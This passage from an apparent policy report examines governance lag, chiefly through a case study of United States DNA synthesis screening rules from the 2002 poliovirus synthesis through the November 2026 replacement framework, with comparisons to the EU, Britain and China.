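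Opponents of a rule can use the same AI tools. Companies could use them to send an agency thousands of detailed comments that it has to answer, or to find more grounds for a lawsuit. AI might then speed up an agency's analysis but also give it much more to analyse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some dangers will arrive before AI that is both superintelligent and safe enough to help with them. They think some remedies, such as reforming slow institutions, are feasible only before the acceleration starts, which is another reason they advise beginning early.

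### DNA synthesis screening

Governments saw the danger of synthetic DNA early but took decades to act on it. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. To screen an order, a company checks whether the sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had made infectious poliovirus without starting from live virus, using published sequence data and short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed.

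| Date | Step in the United States | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| December 2004 | Congress makes it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission | Binding, for one virus |
| December 2006 | A federal advisory board recommends mandatory screening standards | None |
| October 2010 | HHS issues screening guidance | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | HHS revises the guidance | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | The White House issues a screening framework | Condition of federal research funding from 26 April 2025 |
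| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement within 90 days | Framework's status unclear |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | Condition of federal funding, in full force by October 2027 |

The governance lag was two years if the 2004 law counts as the first binding rule, but that law covers only one virus. For screening in general, the lag was 23 years if the 2025 condition counts, and will be 25 if only the fully effective replacement does. For buyers without federal funding, the lag is at least 24 years and has not ended. Nobody is known to have caused serious harm with synthetic DNA, so there is no maturation time from which to calculate an exposure gap.

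Lack of evidence does not explain the delay. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome, which a supplier sent to a house in London. The fragment was harmless because it contained only 78 of the genome's 185,000 letters, but the sale showed how little some suppliers checked their orders. That December the advisory board recommended common screening standards and asked the government to require recipients of federal funding to buy from companies that met them. The government adopted such a requirement more than 17 years later.

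Officials had chosen voluntary guidelines instead. A working group of several agencies, which first met in June 2007, argued that guidelines would be easier to update than a law as the science changed and would not need a new regulatory body to enforce them. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) set out the approach in November, and the department issued the final version in October 2010. But the guidelines then stayed the same for 13 years, until HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). Meanwhile, companies revised their own common protocol in 2017.

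The industry did more than the government in those years. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheap automatic check against a list of dangerous sequences, with no expert review. Critics considered it less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers withdrew it within months. Most leading suppliers then joined a consortium whose members agree to screen their orders. But smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently, according to Mehta and Hopkins, and a company that skips screening can undercut the others. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* is by Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier that wants Congress to make screening compulsory.

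Worry about AI finally produced a binding rule. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI led within six months to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) presented as a way to manage AI's risks. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy only from suppliers and manufacturers that followed the framework. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. The government therefore had considerable leverage, much as the NIH had over recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

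The funding condition took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later President Trump, who had revoked the order on AI in January, ordered a revised or new framework within 90 days. Epstein and colleagues write that the new order canceled the existing condition, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the condition as remaining until the revision.

The deadline passed in August 2025. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked for an explanation in June 2026, more than 400 days after the order. A stricter stage of the 2024 framework was due on 13 October 2026, when suppliers would have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on an official list. On 2 October, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised instructions for this had not appeared.

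The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 18 months after an order that gave officials three months to issue it. Better drafting tools would probably have saved little of this time, because officials had the 2024 framework to work from. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy as considerably stronger. Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA. According to the Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework had suppliers check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

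The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. New ones must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, quotes several experts on the policy's limits. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it doesn't cover machines already in use, so those installed in the years before the rule remain exempt after it takes effect. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST has enough money to do so much work so quickly.

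In this case recognition took about 4 years and response took 19, almost the reverse of the split in the two-part example. If only recognition had shrunk at s = 5, the lag would have fallen from 23 years to 19.8, which gives a b of about 0.09. But most of the 19 years were not rigid, since officials needed only 6 months in one case and 18 in the other once a president had ordered a framework. AI also helped prompt the first order, so technical progress may have shortened response as well as recognition.

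More attention does not reliably produce law, though. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on DNA screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026. The 18 include executive orders, reports, letters and bills, but no statute.

Other governments are no further ahead. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global annual revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. A bill in New Zealand has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024 and is considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. China has no national policy, although its largest suppliers say they follow the consortium's protocol. American rules can reach some foreign suppliers,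 because US buyers make up 30–40% of the world market and suppliers will want to keep them, but a supplier that sells only to private customers has no such incentive.

Only Congress can extend the American duty to every buyer. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and bipartisan bills are before the Senate and the House. NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and pass the result early in its next two-year term, which begins in January 2027. Both bills lapse when the current term ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
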